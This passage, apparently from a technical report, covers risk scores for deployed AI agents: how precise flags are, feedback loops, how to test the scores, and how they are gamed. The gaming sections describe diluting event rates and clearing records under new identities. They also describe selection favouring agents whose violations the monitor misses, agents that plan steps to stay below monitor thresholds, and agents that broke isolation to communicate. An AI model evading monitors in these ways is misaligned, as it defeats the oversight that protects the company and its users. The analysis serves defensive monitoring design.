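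The company can find the cause much sooner by comparing the agents with each other. It divides each agent's weekly count by its expected count and takes the median ratio across all the agents that share the monitor. The median is normally close to 1, and after this change it would be about 1.5. If only Agent A had drifted, the median would stay at 1. The median is more useful than the fleet's total because one agent in a retry loop can inflate the total but hardly moves the median. Once someone has confirmed that the monitor changed, the company can multiply every expected count by 1.5 until it re-baselines the agents. Agent A's 21 events a week are then ordinary, while an agent with 42 still stands out.

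That correction can be wrong for some agents. A classifier that starts to mistake invoice numbers for bank accounts affects only the agents that handle invoices. If there are 50 of them in a fleet of 1,000, the fleet's median stays near 1 and all 50 seem to have drifted. Comparing agents that do similar work is therefore better.

A staged release gives cleaner evidence. For a week, the company runs a random half of the agents on the new classifier and the rest on the old one. In this example, the agents on the old classifier would log about 7,000 events and those on the new one about 10,500, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A busy week or a new type of task would affect both halves about equally.

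### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good test gives mostly wrong flags when few agents have drifted. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents are drifting, and that a weekly test flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest:

| Agents | Drifting | Not drifting | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged once | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Flagged two weeks in a row, independent errors | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Flagged two weeks in a row, 60% of wrongly flagged agents flagged again | 8.1 | 29.7 | 21% |

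The odds show why the last two rows differ so much. Before the test, the odds that an agent is drifting are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A drifting agent is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely to get a flag as a healthy one, so a flag changes the odds to 18 to 99, which is a 15% chance. If the errors in the two weeks are independent, a second flag multiplies the odds by 18 again. But if 60% of wrongly flagged agents get a second wrong flag, a drifting agent is only 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 times as likely as a wrongly flagged one to get a second flag, so the second flag adds very little evidence.

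Waiting for a second flag in a row delays detection. If results are independent from week to week, this test takes 1.1 weeks on average to flag a drifting agent once and 2.3 weeks to flag it twice in a row.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the company does with the flags. Reviewers would find one drifting agent per 100 reviews if they picked agents at random, and one per 6.5 if they reviewed only flagged agents, so the test is very useful for choosing which agents to review. But a company that automatically blocked every flagged agent would stop about 50 healthy agents in a week to catch 9 drifting ones.

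Precision also depends on how common drift is. The same test would have a precision of 49% if 50 agents were drifting and 3.5% if only 2 were. A vendor's precision at one customer is therefore a poor guide to its precision at the next, even if the test works equally well for both. Agents can also drift for harmless reasons. If only 3 of the 9 correctly flagged agents had drifted because of something harmful, about 5% of all flags would lead to a real problem.

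In theory, the CUSUM produces about 8 false alarms a week across the fleet, compared with 50 for this test. That figure accounts for repeated checking but includes only false alarms caused by chance. Errors by the monitor, changes in the mix of tasks and poorly estimated baselines all add more.

### Repeated flags from the same mistake

Suppose Agent A sends a statement to the same supplier every Friday, and the classifier mistakes the supplier's customer number for a bank account number. It will probably make that mistake every Friday. After two months the log contains eight or nine events, but together they are hardly stronger evidence than the first one alone. Merging retries doesn't help, because each event comes from a separate task.

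A company can check for this by removing events that have the same rule and target as one a reviewer has already cleared, then rerunning the test. If Agent A's flag disappears, the second week added no new evidence. If it remains, other tasks are also triggering events, and the case for a review is stronger.

The 60% repeat rate for wrong flags in the table is an assumption, but a company that reviews its flags can measure the rate by checking what share of the agents it cleared last week are flagged again this week. With about 50 cleared agents, one week's figure could be off by 14 percentage points either way, so it is worth collecting a month or two of reviews before relying on the result.

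A flag from a different kind of monitor is usually better evidence than a second flag from the same one. If a fixed rule blocks a file request and a classifier finds bank details in the agent's output, the same mistake probably didn't cause both flags. Two language models reading the same log are less independent, because both may lack the same fact about who authorised the work.

### What reviewers found behind real flags

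Snowflake has published a rare count of what reviewers found when they checked a detector's flags. The company ran its detector on a frozen snapshot of internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions:

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |

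Precision was 3.4%, or 8% if all 28 open cases turned out to be real. Most of the flagged work, including permission checks, troubleshooting and reviews of the company's own defences, only looked like an attack. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which sessions were dangerous, and reviewers needed to know who had asked for the work and what that person was authorised to do.

The detector flagged individual sessions, and the precision of an agent's score could be quite different. If false flags are scattered across many agents while real ones cluster in a few, a score that adds up sessions will be more precise than a single flag. If the same permission check falsely triggers the detector every night, the score may be less precise. The detector looked mainly for people misusing agents, and Snowflake says it was not a general detector of misaligned agents.

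Snowflake does not present the result as production accuracy, because the detector had selected the 610 sessions, the reviewers applied a conservative standard, and 26 cases remained unresolved. The review also can't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed, because it included only flagged sessions.

Another edition of the post, apparently a later one, reports a trial on about 12,000 agent runs by engineering staff. The detector flagged three people. One flag was correct, as an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were developing software in a way that resembled network scanning. One correct flag in three is a much higher precision than 3.4%, but three flags are too few for a reliable estimate.

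For this evaluation, Snowflake also had three reasoning models independently review every run, including those the detector had passed, and sent their disagreements to people. This is a sensible way to look for missed cases without having people read 12,000 runs, but it can't find a case that all three models misjudge. The post does not include the number of missed cases.

The edition with the 610 sessions also mentions 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models but doesn't describe the test. Accuracy is misleading for rare events. If 2 runs in 1,000 are dangerous, a detector that never flags anything is 99.8% accurate.

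Codenotary, which sells monitoring software for agents, gives a much larger number with less evidence. According to Techzine, the company claims that about 7% of more than 3 million agent interactions a day trigger a detection, or around 210,000 a day. The article doesn't report how many of these detections were correct. If 3.4% were, there would be about 7,000 real problems a day, and if half were, there would be 105,000. The detections also combine exposed passwords with heavy token use and abnormal retries, which may only be operational faults. The 7% is therefore not a violation rate, and it is not a suitable benchmark for a company's own agents.

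### How closer monitoring raises a score

A high score leads to closer monitoring, which finds more events and raises the score further. Suppose Agents D and E each commit 10 breaches a week that no automatic monitor catches. Agent E has the higher score, so a reviewer reads half of its tasks and only a tenth of Agent D's. On average the reviewer finds 5 breaches by Agent E and 1 by Agent D. If the score doesn't adjust for the share of tasks reviewed, Agent E looks five times as bad, although both agents commit the same number of breaches.

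*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop for software that decides where to send police patrols. It models the crime record as an urn of red and black balls, which stand for past incidents in two districts. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send an officer to the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour, which makes later patrols more likely to go to that district.

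If crime is equally common in the two districts, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, from nearly all patrols in one district to nearly all in the other. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% to the other, the second district eventually gets practically all the patrols. The police then have almost no new data from the first district to correct the record.

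The researchers also simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime. They paired the district with the most recorded incidents with a randomly chosen district. The first district ended up with all of the patrols, though it should have received 61% based on the estimated crime rates.

Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they do not depend on where police patrol. When these reports and the crimes that patrols discover have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the Oakland district about 66% of patrols instead of the correct 61%. This calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

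Events logged by a gate that checks every task the same way resemble residents' reports, because they don't depend on how closely anyone is watching the agent, while breaches that a reviewer finds by reading extra tasks resemble patrol discoveries. A score built mostly on the gate's log is therefore less exposed to the feedback loop than the patrol software was, until a high score starts to make the gate stricter. Marín and Chaudhary describe how a system with little data on a group can set strict thresholds for it, block more of its actions, record the blocks as anomalies and use them to justify keeping the thresholds strict. AgentCap is exposed to a similar loop, because its denials lower the same trust score it uses to decide later requests.

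KYA avoids part of the problem by keeping its 24-hour score out of its gates' decisions, and Quadri gives the feedback loop as the reason. But this also keeps useful evidence out of those decisions, so an agent with several data leaks this morning faces the same checks this afternoon. The feedback loop can also still run through operators, who see the combined score on a dashboard. If they look harder at the agents with high totals, they will find more violations by those agents.

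To break the loop, Ensign and colleagues discount what the police find in places they visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the software discards 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other district. In simulations with this rule, patrols settled close to the true crime rates.

For agents, the company can instead divide the number of breaches by the share of tasks the reviewer read. If the reviewer found 1 breach in a tenth of Agent D's tasks and 5 in half of Agent E's, the estimate for each agent is 10. Agent D's estimate is much noisier, since a reviewer who reads a tenth of its tasks would miss all 10 breaches about 35% of the time. The method requires a log of which tasks reviewers read, including those in which they found nothing. The random reviews in the fleet's schedule provide a further check.

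### How to test a score

A company can test a score on its own agents before relying on it. It should first settle on the formula, the threshold and the outcome the score is meant to predict, such as a serious confirmed violation within 30 days. Otherwise the company can easily adjust all three until the results look good.

Reviewers then label the flagged agents and a random sample of unflagged ones, without seeing the scores. The flagged agents give the precision. The unflagged ones show how many cases the score misses, but this takes a large sample. In the base-rate example, the test flagged 9 drifting agents and left about 940 agents unflagged. If reviewers sample the unflagged agents and find no drift, many missed cases could still remain:

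| Unflagged agents reviewed | Missed agents that could plausibly remain | Lowest plausible share of drifting agents that the test found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 26% |
| 300 | 7 | 56% |
| 600 | 2 | 82% |

Measuring missed cases takes less work if the company inserts known test events. It copies a quiet month of Agent A's log, adds 2 events a day from a random date onwards and records when the alarm sounds. If it makes 50 copies and the alarm sounds within two weeks in 45 of them, the detection rate is 90%, with a plausible range of 78% to 97%. The same test measures the delay before the alarm, because the company knows when the added events began.

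Editing a log tests only the score. To test the monitor as well, the company can have a test agent send prohibited requests through the live system. Those events need a label so that they don't count against a real agent. Both tests will probably overstate performance, because the people who design the test events tend to think of the same problems as the people who designed the monitor.

The company should also replay past logs, calculating each day's score only from what it knew that day. If a reviewer confirmed a February violation in March, the February scores must not include that verdict. Replay works well for a score that only decides the order of reviews. It is less reliable for a score that blocks actions, because a blocked agent may do something the old log does not contain.

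*agent-risk* (2026) first recorded runs under a gate that let every action through. The researchers chose a threshold using an exploratory log of 300 runs, then used a separate log of 300 runs to predict what gates with live blocking would do. The log shows where a run would stop if the gate ends it at the first block, but not what the agent would try next if the gate lets it try again. In one test, the researchers therefore saved the agent's state at the first action the gate would have blocked and continued from there with the gate switched on.

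They also fixed their prediction for that test before they looked at the live results, so they couldn't adjust it to fit. Another test compared agents that knew about the gate with agents that did not. A company should consider the same comparison, since a replay of old logs can't show how agents will behave once they know about the score.

*STARS* (2026), which scores individual uses of an agent's skills, evaluates a score on how well it ranks cases, how well it is calibrated and how useful it is when reviewers have limited time. For a company that can review 60 agents a week, the most useful measure is the number of real problems among the 60 highest-scoring agents. The company should also report the average delay in finding them, because one score can flag the same problems two weeks later than another.

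Finally, the company should test whether the score works better than a plain count of events. It ranks the agents by each method, reviews the same number of top-ranked agents from each list, and compares the problems found. Suppose that over six months the score finds 5 drifting agents that the count misses, and the count finds 1 that the score misses. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time, so the result is not convincing. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur less than 4% of the time.

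The result of this comparison can depend on the outcome chosen at the start. Agent C has the lowest event rate of the three agents compared earlier but the most events, because it does the most work. If the aim is to find as many breaches as possible, ranking it first may be right, and the plain count could do better. If the aim is to find agents whose behavior has changed, a score based on each agent's baseline should do better, and it isn't worth the extra complexity if it doesn't.

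### The tests behind RiskGate, KYA and AgentCap

None of these three systems comes with evidence of how often its high scores were correct for agents in ordinary use. RiskGate has the least support. It has no measured results yet, only Marín and Chaudhary's worked examples and their check of its design against a published list of agent failures.

Their treatment of false positives also needs checking before anyone runs the software. They say they would rather accept some false positives than miss violations, but the component that learns RiskGate's thresholds loses 2 points for a false positive and only 1 for a missed anomaly. If correct decisions earn nothing, the component scores best by blocking an action only when the chance of a real anomaly is above two-thirds. Rewarding both kinds of correct decision equally would lower that figure, but never below one-half, so the rule is lenient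 in both cases, contrary to their stated aim.

KYA has more tests, but most of them concern the software or its monitors. Quadri sent 1,200 attack prompts from two public testing tools, and KYA blocked or flagged 1,068 of them (89%). Flagged actions still went ahead, so KYA stopped fewer than 89% of the attacks. The misses were concentrated in attacks that unfolded over several turns. There is no equivalent figure for harmless prompts, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

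In a separate 24-hour attack campaign against 40 agents, clusters of policy events coincided with the attacks. This shows that the signals respond to attacks, but not how the scores behave in a month without attacks. Quadri also tested the multipliers in KYA's static score on six agent definitions. The multipliers moved two agents to a higher risk level and didn't change the level of the one harmless agent. This shows that the multipliers affect the result, but not that the higher levels were correct.

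AgentCap has had the most demanding tests of the three, on public benchmarks of planted-instruction attacks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the same tasks with and without AgentCap, including 949 attacks on one benchmark and 1,054 on the other. The zero attack success rates with GPT-5.4 come from a single run on each benchmark, so they do not show how much the results would vary between runs. Zero successes in 949 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%.

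The benchmarks are much weaker evidence on false positives. One had 97 harmless tasks, and the other had 51 harmless cases built from 17 tasks. If AgentCap wrongly denied a request in 0.4% of harmless tasks, a set of 97 would contain no wrong denials about two-thirds of the time. Yet at 500 tasks a day, that error rate would give Agent A 2 anomalies a day, and each would reduce its trust by 30%.

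## How scores are gamed and what limits it

A test on past logs shows how a score performs while nobody is trying to influence it. Once an organisation uses the score to decide which agents lose access, people may have a reason to influence it. The team that owns an agent wants to avoid restrictions that would interrupt its work. An outsider with influence over the agent, such as an attacker who plants instructions in its email, wants the agent to stay trusted. The agent itself may also drift towards behaviour that keeps its score low, even without intending to, if its developers train or select it for low scores.

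The evidence comes mostly from economic models and published formulas, plus one large study of a public registry of agents.

### Clearing a record with a new identity

An owner can improve an agent's score by deleting the agent and registering it again under another name, whenever the starting score is better than the current one. In KYA, an agent with 12 trust points is in the "blocked" band, but a new agent starts at 50, so re-registering gains it 38 points without any repair. In AgentCap, the same move takes an agent from the sandbox back to 0.8.

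*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed this problem for internet forums and auction sites. In its model, players meet in random pairs and can see the history attached to each other's names. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

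When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the last round, and almost everyone cooperates. If players can freely change names, a cheater can collect the payoff of 2 and return under a new name with no record of cheating. Players could threaten to stop cooperating with everyone after any cheating, but then a single mistake would end all cooperation.

Treating newcomers badly discourages cheats from returning under new names. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway, so a new name is worth less than an old one with a good record. Honest newcomers are treated the same way, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population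 where players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium gives a significantly higher average payoff.

New AI agents could start with limited access and closer review. If each were reviewed weekly for its first five weeks, it would get about four more reviews than on a 30-day schedule. At $100 a review, a company that launches 20 agents a month would spend an extra $8,000 a month, mostly on agents that had done nothing wrong. The agents' owners would also wait longer for full permissions.

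Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, but a fee high enough to deter rich players can shut out poor ones. They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per forum. A company can do something similar more easily, because it issues its agents' identities and doesn't need to keep their owners anonymous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to an accountable person, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. With that link, a company can also add up the events of ten copies of an agent that each stay below the alarm threshold.

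The record should belong to the agent's job and owner, and any replacement or edited version that does the same job should inherit it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes registering an agent again after every change to its definition and retiring the old version. This helps with tracing changes, but if the score belonged to the version, any edit would clear it. The drawback of inheritance is that a properly repaired agent starts with its predecessor's bad record, so someone has to check the repair and decide how much of the old record still applies.

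### Records that outsiders can write

Companies have less control over agents from elsewhere. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries on public blockchains, where agents from different organisations can carry an identity and a history of ratings. It bars an agent's owner and operators from rating that agent. However, as Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found, this rule does little when one person can cheaply open many accounts. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

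| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removal of flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

These percentages don't apply to a company's internal log, because it is much harder to write to than a public registry. But they are a strong reason not to import public ratings into a risk score.

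Outsiders can also damage a good agent's record. KYA deducts a point for each attack an agent receives, so 36 hostile messages could block a new agent even if it refused them all. The company can prevent this by deducting points only for attacks the agent acts on.

A good reputation can tempt an agent to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which a better record brings an agent more business, and therefore more that it could steal. Cheating is profitable when the immediate gain exceeds the value of the lost reputation, the cost of starting again and any financial penalty.

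Suppose a vendor's agent earns $2,000 a month more than a newcomer would, and the vendor could rebuild its record in six months. Losing its reputation would cost the vendor $12,000, which is not enough to deter a dishonest vendor whose agent controls $50,000 in payments. The customer could also demand a deposit of more than $38,000, which the vendor would forfeit after misconduct, but at 8% interest this would cost an honest vendor about $3,000 a year. Gatta and colleagues make the same general point that stakes deter misconduct but can make honest operation more expensive. A $10,000 limit on what the agent can move without approval would be simpler, although someone would have to approve larger payments.

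### Diluting a rate with harmless work

Agent A normally has 2 events in 500 tasks a day, or 4 per 1,000. Suppose its owner adds a health check that runs once a minute and counts as a task. The agent now completes 1,940 tasks a day, and its rate falls to about 1 per 1,000. If its events later rise to 8 a day, the rate returns to about 4 per 1,000. Anyone who compares it with the old baseline will see nothing unusual, although the real work now produces four times as many events.

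The owner may have added the health check for good reasons, so dilution doesn't prove bad faith. A separate baseline for each class of task corrects for dilution whatever the owner's motive. Health checks have an expected event count near zero, so adding them leaves Agent A's expected total at 2 a day, and 8 events still stand out.

Scores that reward clean outcomes have the same weakness. In AgentCap, an agent needs 79 normal outcomes to regain the trust it lost after one anomaly. Agent A makes that many tool calls in about an hour. If each call counts as an outcome, 79 requests for the time of day would restore as much trust as 79 correct payments. A better score would restore trust for payments only through payments, or weight outcomes by sensitivity as SAFEFLOW does.

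The separate classes need maintenance and give owners another way to hide events, by moving risky work into a class with a high baseline. The system that assigns the work should therefore set the class, and the scoring team should approve any new class.

### Tolerance after a long clean record

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory store that several agents share. To stop an agent from filling it with false information, the software keeps a trust score for each one and updates it after every signal:

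t′ = t + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here n is the number of earlier signals about the agent, good or bad, and δ is the size of the new one. A flag for suspicious content has a δ of −0.03, and a consistent write has a δ of +0.01. Each agent starts with a score of 1.0, and the software blocks it from writing or deleting when its score falls below 0.3.

The denominator stabilises the score by making each signal count for less as the record grows. It also makes an old agent very hard to block. The last column assumes that trust stands at 1.0 when the flags begin:

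| Earlier signals | Trust lost for one flag | Flags in a row before a block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 27 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 289 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | About 2,650 |

If each of Agent A's tasks produced a signal, the agent would have 1,000 signals after two days and 10,000 after twenty. An attacker who took over the agent at that point could write a lot of false information before the score stopped it.

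Bhardwaj tested an agent that behaved well at first and then turned bad. Its trust fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough for a block. But the test replaced the published formula with a Beta distribution with a starting trust of 0.667, and the agent had only 100 good operations before it changed. The result is weak evidence of how the published formula would respond after 10,000 good operations.

One fix is to cap n at, say, 100. Each flag would then change the score by at least 0.015, and 47 in a row would block an agent no matter how far its record exceeds the cap. However, the score would be less stable, because mistaken flags would also keep their full effect on healthy agents.

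An exponential moving average limits memory in another way. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) uses one for agents that present new skills for inspection:

new trust = ρ × old trust + (1 − ρ) × latest result

With ρ at 0.99, the worst possible result lowers an agent's trust by 1%, whether its record contains 1,000 results or 100,000. However, the effect of bad behaviour on the average fades as quickly as the effect of good behaviour. After 69 perfect results, half of the damage from any earlier violation is gone. This is another reason to score confirmed serious violations separately, as in the earlier formula with one term for serious events and one for drift.

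SuperLocalMemory's rule has a second problem that capping n doesn't fix. Three consistent writes make up for one flag at any record length, so an agent whose signals were 20% flags and 80% consistent writes would gain trust on average. The size of the penalty needs to reflect how many violations the company will tolerate, and for most companies one in five is far too many.

A baseline that follows the agent can create tolerance as well, because it adapts to a slow rise in violations.

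### Owners who change the record

The team that owns an agent can improve its score without changing the agent. If Agent A had 28 events last week and its team relabels 14 of them as test traffic, the doubled rate disappears. The new labels may be correct, so a company can't just forbid relabelling.

KYA restricts some of these changes. It accepts only event types from a fixed list, so an owner can't invent a harmless category. A customer can lower the score at which an agent counts as "critical" but can't raise it. In the static score, an unknown source of input adds more points than a declared one, so an owner gains nothing by leaving the field blank.

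KYA's static score gives 30 points to an agent that runs without human oversight and none to an agent that needs a person's approval for every action. A team under pressure could still lower its agent's score by declaring an approval step that nobody performs. Someone outside the team should check that the approvals appear in the log.

KYA also protects the log. Each entry carries a code computed from the entry, the previous code and a secret key, so a person without the key can't alter an old entry unnoticed. But Quadri assumes a trusted operator holds the key. If that operator is the team whose agent is under review, the team could rewrite the entries and recompute the codes. The codes also can't reveal an event the software never logged.

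The company should give the key, the thresholds and the final decision on labels to people who don't own the agent. The owner can request a change and give reasons, and the log should keep the original label beside the new one. Kaptein and colleagues recommend storing the policy version in force at each step. If a threshold changes on Monday, a reviewer can score Monday's events under both versions and see how much of any improvement in the score comes from the new threshold.

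Having someone other than the agent's owner score it slows down legitimate corrections. The owner usually knows the agent's work best, and an independent scorer may need a day to confirm what the owner knew at once. The scorer could reduce the delay by accepting routine requests immediately and later checking a random tenth of them. If a team relabels 60% of its events when similar teams relabel 10%, the scorer should look more closely, though the team may just have an inaccurate monitor.

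### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent can have few logged events because it behaves well or because the monitor misses the kind of violations it commits, so selecting for low risk scores favours both types of agent.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions of an agent and keeps those for which the monitor logs no violations. Per 1,000 tasks, 900 ordinary versions commit 4 violations each, 50 careful versions commit 1, and 50 "hidden" versions commit 8. The monitor catches every violation by the ordinary and careful versions, but only 1 in 8 by the hidden ones.

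| Versions kept | Ordinary | Careful | Hidden | Logged violations per 1,000 tasks | True violations per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 900 | 50 | 50 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| No events in 1,000 tasks | 16 | 18 | 18 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| No events in 2,000 tasks | 0.3 | 7 | 7 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The logged rate falls by more than two-thirds, while the true rate rises slightly. A longer test removes the ordinary versions but can't distinguish careful versions from hidden ones, because both produce 1 logged event per 1,000 tasks. Nobody in this example tries to deceive anyone. A company can produce the same effect without any training if its teams retire high-scoring agents and copy the settings of low-scoring ones.

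Selection doesn't always fail this way. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which form applies depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to cases where the gap depends on the goal. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap. If both follow a normal distribution, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal among cases where M exceeds a high threshold m is about

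(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, four-fifths of a very good measurement reflects the goal. Selecting harder on the measure still improves the goal here, although the measure becomes almost useless for ranking the remaining cases. In another example, the gap can be extremely large and tends to be larger when the goal is low, so the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises.

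These results apply to risk scores only by analogy, because they concern measures that can rise without limit, and an agent can't have fewer than zero events. Still, they suggest that the effect of selecting for low scores depends on how bad the violations the monitor misses could be. Selection probably helps if the monitor misses only an occasional refused request, but if it doesn't cover a channel through which data could leave, selection could favour agents that use that channel.

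Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures, but leave the method to later work. In the example above, a second monitor that caught half of the hidden violations would reduce the number of hidden versions that pass 1,000 tasks from 18 to fewer than 1. The true rate among the versions kept would fall to 2.5. A second monitor with the same blind spot would lower neither number, and any second monitor adds its own false positives.

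### Agents that take the monitor into account

Selection can favour hidden violations even if the agent doesn't model the monitor. An agent that does model it could also plan its actions to avoid detection. Kaptein and colleagues assume in their framework that agents aren't "modeling the governance layer" and choosing sequences of actions that stay below its thresholds. They consider this assumption reasonable for current agents, which they believe have no lasting model of themselves across tasks and no incentive to evade controls.

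They also call the assumption fragile. An agent with long-term memory, access to its own policy scores and a task that conflicts with the rules could learn to reach a prohibited outcome through steps that each look acceptable. In their view, runtime checks of this kind catch incidental violations but can't anticipate an agent's strategy. They suggest simulating what the agent would do next before allowing the current step, but leave open whether that can be made reliable.

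Kaptein and colleagues wrote this in March 2026. In July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated with each other, even though they were supposed to be isolated. This makes it harder to assume that agents won't interfere with the controls on them, though it doesn't show that these agents were managing a risk score.

A company can remove two of the conditions by keeping scores out of the agent's context and keeping records of past blocks out of its long-term memory. It should also avoid using the score as a training reward. The drawback is that the agent learns less from legitimate corrections. If it sees only an error, and not the reason a gate blocked its request, it may try again 20 times instead of choosing a permitted route.

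### Secrecy and explanation

Owners need more detail than the label "high risk" to tell whether to repair a prompt, request a permission or contest a mistake. But if they know every weight and threshold, they can adjust the agent until its score falls without fixing the cause.

KYA's weights are public, and its static score comes with codes that identify which combinations of traits raised it. Microsoft keeps its formula private, but an owner who sees the events and the score every day can still work out roughly how much each event changes the score.

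A restriction notice can be useful without disclosing the scoring formula. The notice to Agent A's owner could list the agent's requests for three payroll files on Tuesday and the rise in its events from 2 to 5 a day over the past week. It should also include the rule and instructions for contesting the decision, but it doesn't need to include the number of events that would have avoided the restriction.

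An independent reviewer needs the full formula, the inputs and the version in force to check whether the company applied its rules correctly. For this reason, Kaptein and colleagues want policy checks to give the same output for the same inputs.

The company should keep secret which tasks it will pick for random review. An owner can't infer next week's sample from last week's scores, and disclosing that the company samples tasks doesn't weaken the method.

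### What random reviews and separate measures can reveal

Random review can distinguish the careful versions from the hidden ones in the Goodhart example, because the reviewer reads tasks that the monitor passed. In every 1,000 tasks, a hidden version commits 7 violations that the monitor misses. If a reviewer reads 100 random tasks and recognises every violation, the chance of finding at least one of these is about 50%. With 300 tasks, it is 88%. Reading 300 tasks at three minutes each takes 15 hours, so a company can do this only for a few agents, such as those about to gain access to payments.

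The sample should come from completed work, and someone other than the owner should draw it. If the team knows in advance which tasks a reviewer will read, it can take more care with those.

A company can also keep some measures out of the score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes software that does this for benchmarks. After a benchmark has scored an agent, the software checks whether the agent did the work and whether its claim of success matches the outcome. It reports the findings beside the score and never changes the score.

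For a working agent, the separate measures could be customer complaints or a monthly comparison of payments with invoices. Suppose Agent A's logged events fall from 14 a week to 5 while complaints about disclosed data stay at 6. The agent may have stopped making harmless mistakes, or the monitor may have stopped catching harmful ones. A reviewer should read the complaints and look for matching log entries.

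These measures have their own errors, arrive late, and lose some of their usefulness once the owner is judged by them. If the company adds complaints to the score, or sets the owner a target for them, the owner has a reason to discourage customers from complaining. A reviewer can still record a violation that a complaint reveals, once it is confirmed.
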